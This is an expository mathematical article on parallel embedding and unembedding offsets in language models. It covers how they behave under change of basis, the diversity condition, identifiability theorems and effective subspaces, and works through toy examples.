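# Parallel vectors in language models and whether they survive a change of basis

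## What are embeddings, unembeddings and parallel vectors?

A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every word it can output. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives the step between the two words. Pairs of words related in the same way, by grammar or meaning, often have similar steps. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Researchers have found similar patterns for plurals, verb tenses, translations and pairs like "king" and "queen".

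Two models can give every next word the same probability in every text and still have different vectors. A parallel between vectors in one model could therefore be a quirk of how that model stores its numbers, or it could be something that every model with the same predictions must have. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) poses this question and proves that the parallel does carry over to the other models, but only within a certain subspace. Understanding this result requires exact definitions of the vectors, of "parallel" and of "within a subspace".

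### From vectors to probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for its experiments, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The text so far is the context, x. For each token y, the model computes the probability p(y|x) that y comes next.

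That probability depends on two vectors, each with d entries. The embedding, f(x), is a vector that the model computes for the whole context just before it makes its prediction. The unembedding, g(y), is a vector that belongs to token y and is the same in every context. In this version of Llama 2, d is 4,096.

Multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results gives their dot product, f(x)·g(y). This number is the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

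p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Exponentials are positive, so every token has a nonzero probability and the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is defined.

A toy model with two dimensions and four tokens shows the arithmetic. Suppose some context has the embedding f(x) = (1, 1):

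| Token y | g(y) | Logit | Probability (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.08 |
| easiest | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.61 |
| lucky | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.08 |
| luckiest | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.22 |

The symbols vary, but the formula is the same. Park and colleagues and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) both use λ(x) and γ(y) for the two vectors.

A word has an unembedding only if it is a single token. Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no unembedding to compare with others. Some tokens are also both whole words and fragments of other words. For example, "bas" is a French word but also a fragment of "basalt" and "baseline". Park and colleagues could drop the split words from their tests, but they had no fix for the shared fragments, which they say add a lot of noise. They had only nine usable pairs for the change from adjective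 to superlative.

### Where the vectors sit in a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. To predict the next token, the model multiplies h(x), the vector at the last position after the final layer, by an output matrix with one row per token. If w(y) is the row for token y, the logit for y is w(y)·h(x). This has the form f(x)·g(y), with f(x) = h(x) and g(y) = w(y).

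Some models also add a bias, a constant b(y) that raises or lowers a token's score in every context. Marconato and colleagues, who work through the case of an open model called GPT-J and follow an earlier derivation by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues, absorb the bias with one extra coordinate:

f(x) = (1, h(x)) and g(y) = (b(y), w(y))

With the bias included as an extra coordinate, the dot product is now b(y) + w(y)·h(x), as it should be. This is mostly a change of notation, but in a model with biases, the step from one token to another now includes the difference between their biases. Two steps that are parallel in the output matrix may therefore not be parallel once this coordinate is added.

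These vectors are easy to extract from a real model. For its experiments, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) takes unembeddings from the weight matrix of the output layer. It collects embeddings from the final transformer layer, for the first 256 tokens of each of 10,000 text sequences. This gives up to 2.56 million embeddings, because every stretch of text is a new context with its own embedding f(x). The unembeddings are the same for every context.

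The word "embedding" can also refer to a token's input vector, which a transformer looks up in a table as its first step. Each token has one fixed input vector, regardless of the surrounding text. The embedding f(x) is computed at the end of the network and depends on the whole context. Some models reuse the input table as their output matrix, so a token's input vector and its unembedding are the same, but f(x) is still a different object.

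The hidden layers lie between the two ends. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the softmax formula covers only the vector that enters the final multiplication. The proof of a theorem about that formula therefore doesn't cover claims about the middle of the network. The middle layers may well have tidy geometry of their own, but the evidence for it is separate and concerns different vectors. In studies that the survey reviews, simple linear methods for detecting and changing sentiment worked best in the middle layers and got weaker towards the end of the network.

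Static word vectors, as in the older systems word2vec and GloVe, assign one fixed vector to each word and involve no transformer. Parallel steps first became famous with these vectors, through analogy tests such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" An unembedding resembles a static word vector in that neither changes with context. But the two are trained differently, so a result about one needs further argument before it applies to the other.

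### Offsets and log-odds

A single logit means little by itself, because a token's probability depends on how its logit compares with those of all the other tokens. The difference between two unembeddings, g(y₁) − g(y₀), has a clear meaning as the offset from token y₀ to token y₁.

To see why, take the ratio p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x). Both probabilities have the same Z(x) underneath, so it cancels and leaves exp(f(x)·g(y₁)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)). The logarithm of this ratio is f(x)·g(y₁) − f(x)·g(y₀), and collecting terms gives

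log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The left side is the log-odds of the two tokens, which is positive when y₁ is more likely than y₀. So in any context, the relative probability of two tokens depends on their unembeddings only through the offset. In the toy model, the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is (0, 2). Its dot product with (1, 1) is 2, so "easiest" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "easy". The probabilities in the table, 0.61 and 0.08, have this ratio before rounding.

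Embeddings also have offsets. Park and colleagues compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The dot product of the difference between these two embeddings and the offset from "king" to "queen" equals how much changing the pronoun shifts the log-odds of those two words.

### Span, rank and projection

The remaining terms come from linear algebra, and most of them can be pictured using arrows that all start from one point on the floor of a room. The span of a set of arrows is everything you can reach by stretching, shrinking or reversing them and adding the results. Two arrows that lie flat and point along different lines span the whole floor, so a third flat arrow doesn't enlarge the span.

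The rank of a set of vectors is the dimension of its span. The flat arrows have rank 2, however many there are, and adding one that rises off the floor makes the rank 3. The rank of a table of numbers is the rank of its rows. Llama 2's table of unembeddings has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each, so its rank is at most 4,096.

Orthogonal projection onto the floor replaces each arrow with the shadow it casts under a light directly overhead. The shadow is the closest flat arrow to the original, and the missing part stands at right angles to the floor. If the coordinates are east, north and up, projecting just sets the last one to zero, so (1, 2, 5) becomes (1, 2, 0). The floor is one example of a subspace, a flat region through the starting point. For a subspace of any dimension k, choose k vectors s₁, …, sₖ of length 1 that span it and stand at right angles to one another. The projection P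 then sends a vector v to

Pv = (s₁·v)s₁ + … + (sₖ·v)sₖ

If f lies flat on the floor, projecting v onto the floor doesn't change their dot product (f·v = f·Pv), because the vertical part of v contributes nothing. So if all of a model's embeddings lay flat, changing the heights of its unembeddings would not change its predictions.

### What counts as parallel

Two vectors u and v are parallel if u = βv for some nonzero number β. In the toy model, the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is (0, 2) and the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" is (0, 1), so they are parallel with β = 2.

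If u = βv, then f(x)·u = β(f(x)·v) for every context x. By the log-odds formula, the log-odds of one pair are therefore always β times the log-odds of the other. In the toy model, the two log-odds are 2 and 1 at the embedding (1, 1), and −2 and −1 at (1, −1), the embedding of a context that favours the plain forms.

β can be negative, which means that the vectors point in opposite directions and whatever raises one pair's log-odds lowers the other's. Reversing one of the pairs flips the sign, so the offset from "luckiest" to "lucky" is also parallel to the offset from "easy" to "easiest", with β = −2. Park and colleagues and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) accept only positive multiples, because they use a direction to represent a concept, and going from male to female is a different change from going from female to male. The multiple can still be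 any positive size, and Park and colleagues note that it may differ between the pair "king" and "queen" and the French pair "roi" and "reine".

Marconato and colleagues exclude β = 0 because allowing it would make the relation asymmetric. The zero vector would be parallel to every v, since 0 = 0·v, but a nonzero v would not be parallel to the zero vector.

Two vectors u and v are parallel within a subspace if their projections onto it are parallel: Pu = βPv for some nonzero β. For example, (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, −3) are not parallel, but their projections onto the floor, where the third coordinate is zero, are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), which are parallel with β = ½. Vectors that are parallel in the whole space are parallel within every subspace, but vectors that are parallel within one subspace may not be parallel in the whole space. Two vertical vectors both project to zero on the floor, so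 they count as parallel within it, because 0 = β·0 holds for any β. A vertical vector and a slanted one are not parallel within the floor, because only one of their projections is zero.

### Parallel, equal and similar offsets

People often describe the "easy" and "lucky" pattern loosely, and at least three different claims can hide behind the description.

Two offsets can be parallel whatever their lengths, but they are equal only if β = 1. When they are equal, the four unembeddings are the corners of a parallelogram or lie along one line. In the toy model, moving "luckiest" from (0, 2) to (0, 3) would make both offsets (0, 2). Equal offsets constrain the predictions much more than parallel ones. Parallel offsets only require the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" to keep a fixed ratio to the log-odds of "luckiest" over "lucky", whereas equal offsets require the two log-odds to be the same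 in every context.

High cosine similarity is a weaker claim than either. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Non-zero vectors are parallel exactly when it is 1 or −1, and a value close to 1 does not guarantee that predictions are close to proportional. Suppose the toy model also had "cheap" and "cheapest", with an offset of (0.4, 2). Its cosine similarity with (0, 2) is 0.98, which most people would call parallel. At the embedding (0, 1), both pairs have log-odds of 2. At (5, 0), "easy" and "easiest" are equally likely, but "cheapest" is still 7.4 times as likely as "cheap", so no single β fits both contexts.

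The claims also differ in which changes of coordinates they survive, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements on this basis. Any invertible linear map keeps equal offsets equal and parallel offsets parallel, but cosine similarity is only guaranteed to stay the same under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. The paper criticizes researchers for switching between such notions without noticing. One of its examples is a study of why chatbots refuse requests, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues used a single vector in two ways. They added it to the model's hidden vectors, where its length matters, and deleted its direction from them, where its length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but they are evidence about slightly different things.

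Park and colleagues tested 27 relations between words in Llama 2, including the superlative. For each relation, they averaged the offsets of all the pairs but one, then measured how far the left-out pair's offset pointed along that average. They did the same with the offsets between 100,000 random pairs of words for comparison. Their measure was a dot product adjusted for how the unembeddings vary across the vocabulary, rather than the ordinary cosine. In 26 of the relations, the related pairs lined up much better than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". Even in the other 26, the offsets are only approximately parallel, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so a theorem about exactly parallel offsets describes an idealised Llama 2.

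## When do two models make the same predictions?

Two language models are distribution-equivalent if they give every token the same probability in every context. Adding one vector to all the unembeddings never changes a model's predictions, and neither does rewriting all its vectors in new coordinates. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a condition under which distribution-equivalent models of the same dimension differ essentially only by these two changes. Parallel offsets stay parallel under both changes, so when the condition holds, the same offsets are parallel in both models.

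### Adding one vector to all unembeddings

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding g(y) changes each logit from f(x)·g(y) to f(x)·g(y) + f(x)·c. The extra term is the same for every token y, so it multiplies both the numerator of the softmax and its denominator, Z(x), by exp(f(x)·c). These factors cancel, so the predicted probabilities don't change.

In the toy model, the logits at the embedding (1, 1) are 1, 3, 1 and 2. Adding (3, −1) to all four unembeddings raises every logit by 2, to 3, 5, 3 and 4, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The offsets don't change either, because the added vector cancels when one unembedding is subtracted from another.

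Adding the same vector c to every embedding, however, can change the predictions. It changes the log-odds of y₁ over y₀ by c·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which is usually not zero. In the toy model, adding (0, 1) to every embedding raises the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" by 2, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4 in every context.

### Changing the basis

A d×d matrix A turns a vector v into another vector, Av, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of v. The matrix is invertible if another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. The transpose, Aᵀ, has the rows of A as its columns and lets us move a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other: (Au)·v = u·(Aᵀv).

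A change of basis multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix A and every unembedding by the inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ, which is the inverse of Aᵀ. The two matrices cancel in every logit:

(A f(x))·(A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)·(Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)·g(y)

The simplest case is a change of scale, such as multiplying all the embeddings by ten and dividing all the unembeddings by ten. Another case uses the matrix A that sends (a, b) to (a, a + b). Its inverse transpose sends (r, s) to (r − s, s). The dot product of the new vectors is a(r − s) + (a + b)s, which equals ar + bs, the dot product of the old ones.

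The table applies both kinds of change to the toy model, with two contexts:

| | Original | Shifted by (3, −1) | New basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| g("easy") | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | (1, 0) |
| g("easiest") | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| g("lucky") | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| g("luckiest") | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| f(context 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| f(context 2) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
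| Logits in context 1 | 1, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 5, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Logits in context 2 | 1, −1, −1, −2 | 5, 3, 3, 2 | 1, −1, −1, −2 |
| Offset from "easy" to "easiest" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

All three models make the same predictions, and in all three the first offset is twice the second.

Any change of basis keeps parallel offsets parallel. If u = βv, then A⁻ᵀu = β(A⁻ᵀv), so β stays the same too. A change of basis also can't make non-parallel offsets parallel, because undoing it is another change of basis, which would keep them parallel.

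Lengths and angles can change with the basis. In the new basis, the two offsets have lengths of about 2.83 and 1.41 instead of 2 and 1. The ratio of their lengths stays the same only because they are parallel. The offset from "luckiest" to "easiest" is (1, 0) in both bases, so it keeps its length while the others grow. The angle between it and the offset from "easy" to "easiest" changes from 90 to 135 degrees, and the angle between the embeddings of the two contexts changes from 90 to about 63 degrees. The cosine similarity of two offsets can therefore change while every prediction stays the same.

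The dot product of an embedding and an unembedding offset survives a change of basis because it is the log-odds of two tokens. If it is zero, the two tokens are equally likely in that context. An embedding that is perpendicular to an offset therefore stays perpendicular to it in every basis, but two offsets that are perpendicular to each other in one basis may not be in another.

The two models make the same predictions for any invertible matrix A, including those that don't preserve lengths and angles as rotations and reflections do. For the version of Llama 2 in the earlier examples, which has 4,096 dimensions, A has about 16.8 million entries, and almost any choice of entries makes it invertible.

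In a model with biases, a change of basis can also shift the hidden vectors. Adding a vector v to every h(x) adds w(y)·v to the score of token y, and subtracting the same amount from its bias b(y) leaves the score unchanged. If the bias is treated as an extra coordinate, the shift turns the embedding (1, h(x)) into (1, h(x) + v). An invertible matrix can do this by adding multiples of the constant 1 to the other coordinates.

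### How much do the predictions determine?

The harder question is the converse, whether two models that make the same predictions must have vectors that differ only by a shift and a change of basis.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks are almost never identifiable. For example, Roeder and colleagues note that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. They therefore ask how far the predictions determine the functions f and g, rather than the weights. They treat two networks with different weights as the same if they compute the same vectors.

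The mathematics comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to recover hidden sources from signals that mix them. A close forerunner is the theorem of Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*. Their model gives the probability of some data x, such as an image, when y is known:

p(x|y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y)

The function f is provably unique up to multiplication by a matrix and the addition of a constant vector. The constant appears because these probabilities sum to 1 over x rather than over y, so adding a constant vector to f leaves them unchanged, as adding one to g does in a language model.

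That theorem doesn't cover text, because it requires f to be differentiable with a full-rank matrix of derivatives, and a sequence of tokens can't vary continuously. Roeder and colleagues, who describe *ICE-BeeM* as concurrent work, prove a theorem that doesn't require derivatives. It applies to any model with the softmax form, and their examples include GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Extra restrictions on the vectors can reduce this freedom much further. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that if the values of f fill exactly the region where no coordinate is negative, the coordinates are fixed except for order, scale and starting points. A standard language model has no such restriction, so its predictions don't determine the individual coordinates of its final vectors.

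### The diversity condition

The theorem assumes that the vectors are varied enough. A model meets this diversity condition if its embeddings span the whole d-dimensional space and its unembedding offsets do too.

To find the span of the offsets, we only need the offsets g(y) − g(y₀) from one pivot token y₀. Every other offset is a difference of two of these, so including the others doesn't change the span. In the toy model with "easy" as the pivot, the offsets to "easiest" and "lucky" are (0, 2) and (−1, 1), which point along different lines and so span the plane. The two embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) also span the plane, so the toy model meets the condition.

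A model needs at least d + 1 tokens to meet the condition, because one of them must be the pivot. Language models have enough tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, and conclude that it easily satisfies the condition. Roeder and colleagues note that random starting weights make the offsets from d + 1 tokens independent with probability 1.

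Neither argument shows that a trained model meets the condition. The vectors of a large vocabulary can span the space, but 50,000 vectors can also all lie in one plane. The argument from random weights is about unembeddings, and the condition also concerns the embeddings that the whole network computes after training. This matters because two models that fail the condition can make the same predictions even when no matrix converts one model's vectors into the other's.

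### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two models have the same tokens and the same dimension d and are distribution-equivalent, and at least one of them meets the diversity condition. Write f and g for the vectors of one model and f′ and g′ for those of the other. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every context x and token y,

f′(x) = A f(x)

g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀))

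This relation is called linear equivalence. The two models can have different architectures (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*). For example, one could have many more hidden layers than the other.

The proof constructs A from the unembeddings. The toy model can illustrate this construction, with its original version as the first model and its new-basis version as the second. We treat the matrix connecting them as unknown. We assume that f′ and g′ belong to a model that meets the diversity condition.

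The first step gets rid of Z(x), which may differ between the two models. Equal probabilities give equal log-odds, and Z(x) cancels in the log-odds. Comparing each token y with the pivot y₀ gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

In the toy example, let "easy" be the pivot. Suppose some context has the embedding (a, b) in the first model and (p, q) in the second. The offset from "easy" to "easiest" is (0, 2) in the first model and (−2, 2) in the second, so

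2b = −2p + 2q

One equation isn't enough to find both p and q, so the next step collects more of them. By the diversity condition, there are d tokens whose offsets from the pivot in the second model are linearly independent, meaning that none lies in the span of the others. Make these offsets the columns of a d×d matrix L′, and make the first model's offsets for the same tokens the columns of L. The d equations then become one:

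L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

The columns of L′ are independent, so L′ and its transpose are invertible. Multiplying both sides by L′⁻ᵀ gives

f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ f(x)

Equivalently, f′(x) = A f(x), where A = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ. The matrices L and L′ contain only unembeddings, which don't depend on the context, so the same A works for every x. The relation is therefore linear, however complicated the networks that compute f and f′ are.

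The toy model has two dimensions, so it needs one more equation. The offset from "easy" to "lucky" is (−1, 1) in the first model and (−2, 1) in the second, which gives

−a + b = −2p + q

Subtracting this from the earlier equation gives q = a + b, and then p = a. So A sends (a, b) to (a, a + b), which is the change of basis that produced the second model. Using "luckiest" in place of "lucky" gives the same answer. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that A never depends on the choice of pivot or of the other tokens.

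We still need to show that A is invertible. The diversity condition guarantees d contexts whose embeddings in the second model are linearly independent. Each of these embeddings is A times the corresponding embedding in the first model, so the outputs of A span all d dimensions. A is therefore a d×d matrix of rank d, which makes it invertible.

The last step finds the map between the unembedding offsets. Replacing f′(x) with A f(x) in the log-odds equation and moving A across the dot product gives

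f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)·Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

So the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) and Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) have the same dot product with every embedding f(x). Their difference is therefore perpendicular to all the first model's embeddings, which span the whole space because A⁻¹ maps the second model's embeddings to them. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to the whole space, so the two vectors are equal. Multiplying both by A⁻ᵀ gives the formula in the theorem.

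### Which assumptions can be relaxed?

The theorem above is from Marconato and colleagues and assumes less than the earlier version by Roeder and colleagues. As Marconato and colleagues restate it, the earlier version requires both models to meet a diversity condition. The newer version requires this of only one model, because the other then meets it automatically. A is invertible, so it turns vectors that span the space into vectors that span the space.

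They also relax the condition on embeddings. The earlier version, as they restate it, requires the differences between embeddings to span the space, while theirs requires only that the embeddings themselves span it. The toy model meets only the relaxed condition, because its two embeddings, (1, 1) and (1, −1), span the plane, but their difference, (0, 2), spans only a line. The earlier condition also fails for every model that has its bias as an extra coordinate. That coordinate is 1 in every embedding, so it is 0 in every difference, and the differences can't span the whole space.

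A more general theorem in the same paper requires neither the diversity condition nor equal dimensions for the two models. Without these assumptions, invertible maps connect only certain parts of the models' spaces.

### Why do only offsets of unembeddings carry meaning?

The theorem matches up single embeddings but only offsets between unembeddings. For single unembeddings, the 2026 proof of Nielsen and colleagues gives, in the notation used here,

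g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + b

where b is the same vector for every token.

An appendix to the paper by Roeder and colleagues omits b from this relation, which can't be right in general. In the table above, the shift moves "lucky" from (0, 1) to (3, 0). "Luckiest" starts at (0, 2), twice as far along the same direction, so a matrix that moved "lucky" this way would send "luckiest" to (6, 0). The shift moves it to (3, 1) instead. The appendix loses the constant term when it deletes a column from each of two matrices. The result for embeddings has a separate proof and is unaffected.

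Because b is arbitrary, you can move any one token's unembedding anywhere without changing the predictions, as long as you move all the others by the same amount. In the toy model, subtracting (0, 1) from every unembedding turns "lucky" into the zero vector. You therefore can't learn anything about the predictions from the length of a single unembedding alone, or from the angle between two of them. Shifts don't preserve parallelism between unembeddings either. In the original toy model, "lucky" and "luckiest" are parallel, at (0, 1) and (0, 2), but adding (3, −1) to every unembedding moves them to (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are not parallel. Shifting the unembeddings is like changing the zero point for altitude, which changes every mountain's height but not the difference in height between any two.

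A convention can remove the ambiguity. In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues centre the unembeddings by subtracting their average from each one, so that they add up to zero. If both models follow this convention, b must be zero and A⁻ᵀ alone relates their individual unembeddings. But a centred unembedding is also an offset, from the average unembedding to the token's.

### Parallels in the whole space

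The theorem implies that if two models make the same predictions and meet the diversity condition, two offsets are parallel in one model exactly when they are parallel in the other. Suppose that in one model the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is β times the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theorem covers both offsets, whichever token is the pivot, because any offset is a difference of two offsets from the pivot. Multiplying both offsets by A⁻ᵀ gives the corresponding offsets in the other model, and the first is still β times the second.

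Therefore, if two distribution-equivalent models have the same dimension and meet the condition, unembedding offsets that are exactly parallel in one are exactly parallel in the other. The same is true of embedding offsets, which A maps from one model to the other. The offsets are parallel in the whole space, not just after projection onto a subspace.

Marconato and colleagues suggest that one reason parallels turn up so often in practice may be that researchers happen to choose dimensions for which the diversity condition holds. The theorem can explain why models with the same predictions share their parallels, but not why a model has any in the first place. It also requires the predictions to match exactly, which Nielsen and colleagues (2026) say will almost never happen with independently trained models.

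## Which directions affect a model's predictions?

When a model fails the diversity condition, some directions in its vector space have no effect on its predictions. Two such models can make the same predictions even if their vectors have unrelated components along those directions. The more general theorem of Marconato and colleagues therefore relates only the parts of the two models' vectors that affect the predictions.

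### Directions with no effect

Suppose we add a third coordinate, height, to the toy model and set it to zero in every embedding. The heights of the unembeddings then have no effect on the predictions.

Adding a vector w to the unembedding g(y) changes the logit of y by f(x)·w. If w is perpendicular to every embedding f(x), the logit stays the same in every context. Each token can have its own w, whereas the common shift from the last section adds the same vector to every unembedding.

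Embeddings can also change without affecting the predictions. If all four unembeddings are at height 3, raising an embedding by 2 adds 6 to the logit of every token, and the softmax cancels any change that all the logits share. The offsets between the unembeddings are all horizontal, so the added vector, (0, 0, 2), is perpendicular to them, though not to the unembeddings themselves. In general, adding a vector to an embedding leaves the predictions unchanged exactly when the vector is perpendicular to every unembedding offset.

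We can't use both freedoms in the same direction. If the embeddings differ in height and the unembeddings do too, the products of those heights enter the log-odds, so the third coordinate affects the predictions.

### The effective subspaces

Let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) be the unembedding offset of a token y from a pivot token y₀. Let F be the span of all the embeddings f(x), and G the span of all the offsets g₀(y). The log-odds of y over y₀ are f(x)·g₀(y). The log-odds for every token determine all the probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

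Write P_F for orthogonal projection onto F, and similarly for other subspaces. The two effective subspaces are:

- M, the projection of G onto F, which contains P_F v for every v in G
- N, the projection of F onto G, which contains P_G u for every u in F

M lies inside F, and N lies inside G. The log-odds depend only on the part of f(x) in M and the part of g₀(y) in N. To show this, start with the fact that f(x) is in F. The part of g₀(y) perpendicular to F contributes nothing, so

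f(x)·g₀(y) = f(x)·P_F g₀(y)

The vector P_F g₀(y) is in M, by the definition of M. So the part of f(x) perpendicular to M contributes nothing either:

f(x)·P_F g₀(y) = P_M f(x)·P_F g₀(y)

Now P_M f(x) is in M and therefore in F. We can put back the part of g₀(y) that we dropped in the first step, because it is perpendicular to F:

P_M f(x)·P_F g₀(y) = P_M f(x)·g₀(y)

This deals with the embeddings. The same argument with the roles of F and G swapped shows that, for any vector in F, only the part of g₀(y) in N contributes to the dot product. P_M f(x) is such a vector, so

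f(x)·g₀(y) = P_M f(x)·P_N g₀(y)

The vector we removed from f(x) is in F and is perpendicular to every offset, and the vector we removed from g₀(y) is in G and is perpendicular to every embedding.

### Two small cases

The vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ have length 1 and lie along the three coordinate axes. In the first case, the embeddings span the plane of e₁ and e₂, and the offsets span the plane of e₁ and e₃. Every embedding has the form (a, b, 0) and every offset the form (p, 0, q). Their dot product is ap, which depends only on the first coordinates. Projecting (p, 0, q) onto F gives (p, 0, 0), and projecting (a, b, 0) onto G gives (a, 0, 0). M and N are therefore both the line along e₁, where the two planes meet.

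Marconato and colleagues use this example, but the published version has a misprint in the projection onto G. The projection should keep the first and third coordinates (e₁e₁ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ), not the second and third.

In the second case, every embedding has the form (a, 0) and every offset has the form (p, p), so their dot product is again ap. Projecting (p, p) onto F gives (p, 0), so M is the horizontal line. Projecting (a, 0) onto G gives (a/2, a/2), so N is the diagonal line. M and N differ, and F and G have only the zero vector in common. If we looked in the overlap of F and G for the directions that affect predictions, we would find none and wrongly conclude that the model gives every token the same probability in every context.

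The cases differ in whether the order of the two projections matters. In the first case, both orders give the same result. In the second, projecting (0, 2) onto F gives zero, and projecting that onto G still gives zero. Projecting (0, 2) onto G first gives (1, 1), and projecting that onto F gives (1, 0). M and N both equal the overlap of F and G only when the order makes no difference.

M and N depend on the vectors a model already has, so changing those vectors can change M and N. In the first case, e₂ is perpendicular to N, but adding it to one token's offset changes that token's log-odds from ap to ap + b. The second coordinate of the embeddings had no effect before only because every offset was zero there. Marconato and colleagues' claim that distortions perpendicular to M and N don't affect the dot products is therefore too broad. To preserve the predictions, changes to the unembeddings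 alone must each be perpendicular to F, apart from a common shift, and changes to the embeddings alone must each be perpendicular to G.

### Effective complexity

M and N always have the same dimension, k, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. In both cases above, k is 1, although the first model has three dimensions and the second has two.

Effective complexity is also the rank of a table of log-odds. The table has a row for every context x and a column for every token y except the pivot, and its entries are f(x)·g₀(y). With "easy" as the pivot, the toy model has this table:

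| | easiest | lucky | luckiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Context 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. Adding a third coordinate to the unembeddings, while the embeddings' third coordinate stays zero, makes the model three-dimensional but doesn't change the table or its rank.

The columns show why the rank equals k. Each column lists the dot products of one offset with all the embeddings. A weighted sum of columns is zero exactly when the same weighted sum of offsets is perpendicular to every embedding, which means its projection onto F is zero. The columns therefore have the same rank as the offsets projected onto F, and those projections span M. By the same reasoning, the rows have the same rank as the embeddings projected onto G, and those projections span N. The rows and columns of a table always have the same rank, so M and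 N have the same dimension.

The table contains only log-odds, which we can calculate from the probabilities without the vectors. Distribution-equivalent models therefore have the same table and the same effective complexity, even if their dimensions differ. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies similar tables for real models, with logits instead of log-odds.

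Effective complexity is also the smallest number of dimensions that can produce the distribution. Replacing each embedding and offset with its coordinates along k perpendicular unit vectors that span M gives a model of that size. The dot products don't change, because only the part of each embedding in M affects them. A model with fewer dimensions can't produce the distribution, because the rank of its log-odds table can't be larger than its dimension. For example, if a model with 4,096 dimensions has an effective complexity of 4,096, no model with 4,095 dimensions can match its predictions exactly.

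A model meets the diversity condition exactly when k = d. A model that fails it has more dimensions than its predictions need, and a smaller model with the same predictions would meet the condition. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) likewise concludes that diversity is best seen as a condition on the model rather than on the data.

### Matching models of different dimensions

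Linear equivalence uses one invertible d×d matrix, so it can't connect models of different dimensions. Extended linear equivalence compares only their effective subspaces. Let the first model have dimension d and effective subspaces M and N, and let the second have dimension d′ and effective subspaces M′ and N′. The models are extended-linearly equivalent if M and M′ have the same dimension and there are matrices A and B such that, for every context x and token y,

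P_M′ f′(x) = A P_M f(x)

P_N′ g₀′(y) = B P_N g₀(y)

A must map M invertibly onto M′, and B must map N invertibly onto N′. They must also satisfy AᵀB = P_M P_N, so (Au)·(Bv) = u·v for every u in M and v in N.

Both matrices have d′ rows and d columns, so they need not be square. The paper defines them as full-rank, but in its proof they have rank k, which can be smaller than both d and d′. They are invertible only as maps between the effective subspaces.

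The second small case is an example, with embeddings (a, 0) and offsets (p, p). A one-dimensional model with embeddings a and offsets p has the same log-odds, ap. The single-row matrix A = (1, 0) sends (a, 0) to a, and the single-row matrix B = (½, ½) sends (p, p) to p. Neither matrix has an ordinary inverse, but each is invertible where it needs to be, A on the line containing the embeddings and B on the line containing the offsets.

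If both models have dimension d and meet the diversity condition, all four effective subspaces are the whole space, so the projections have no effect. The condition on A and B becomes AᵀB = I, where I is the identity matrix. That gives B = A⁻ᵀ, which is ordinary linear equivalence.

Marconato and colleagues prove in Theorem 5, their main result on matching models, that two models with the same tokens are distribution-equivalent if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent, whatever the models' dimensions.

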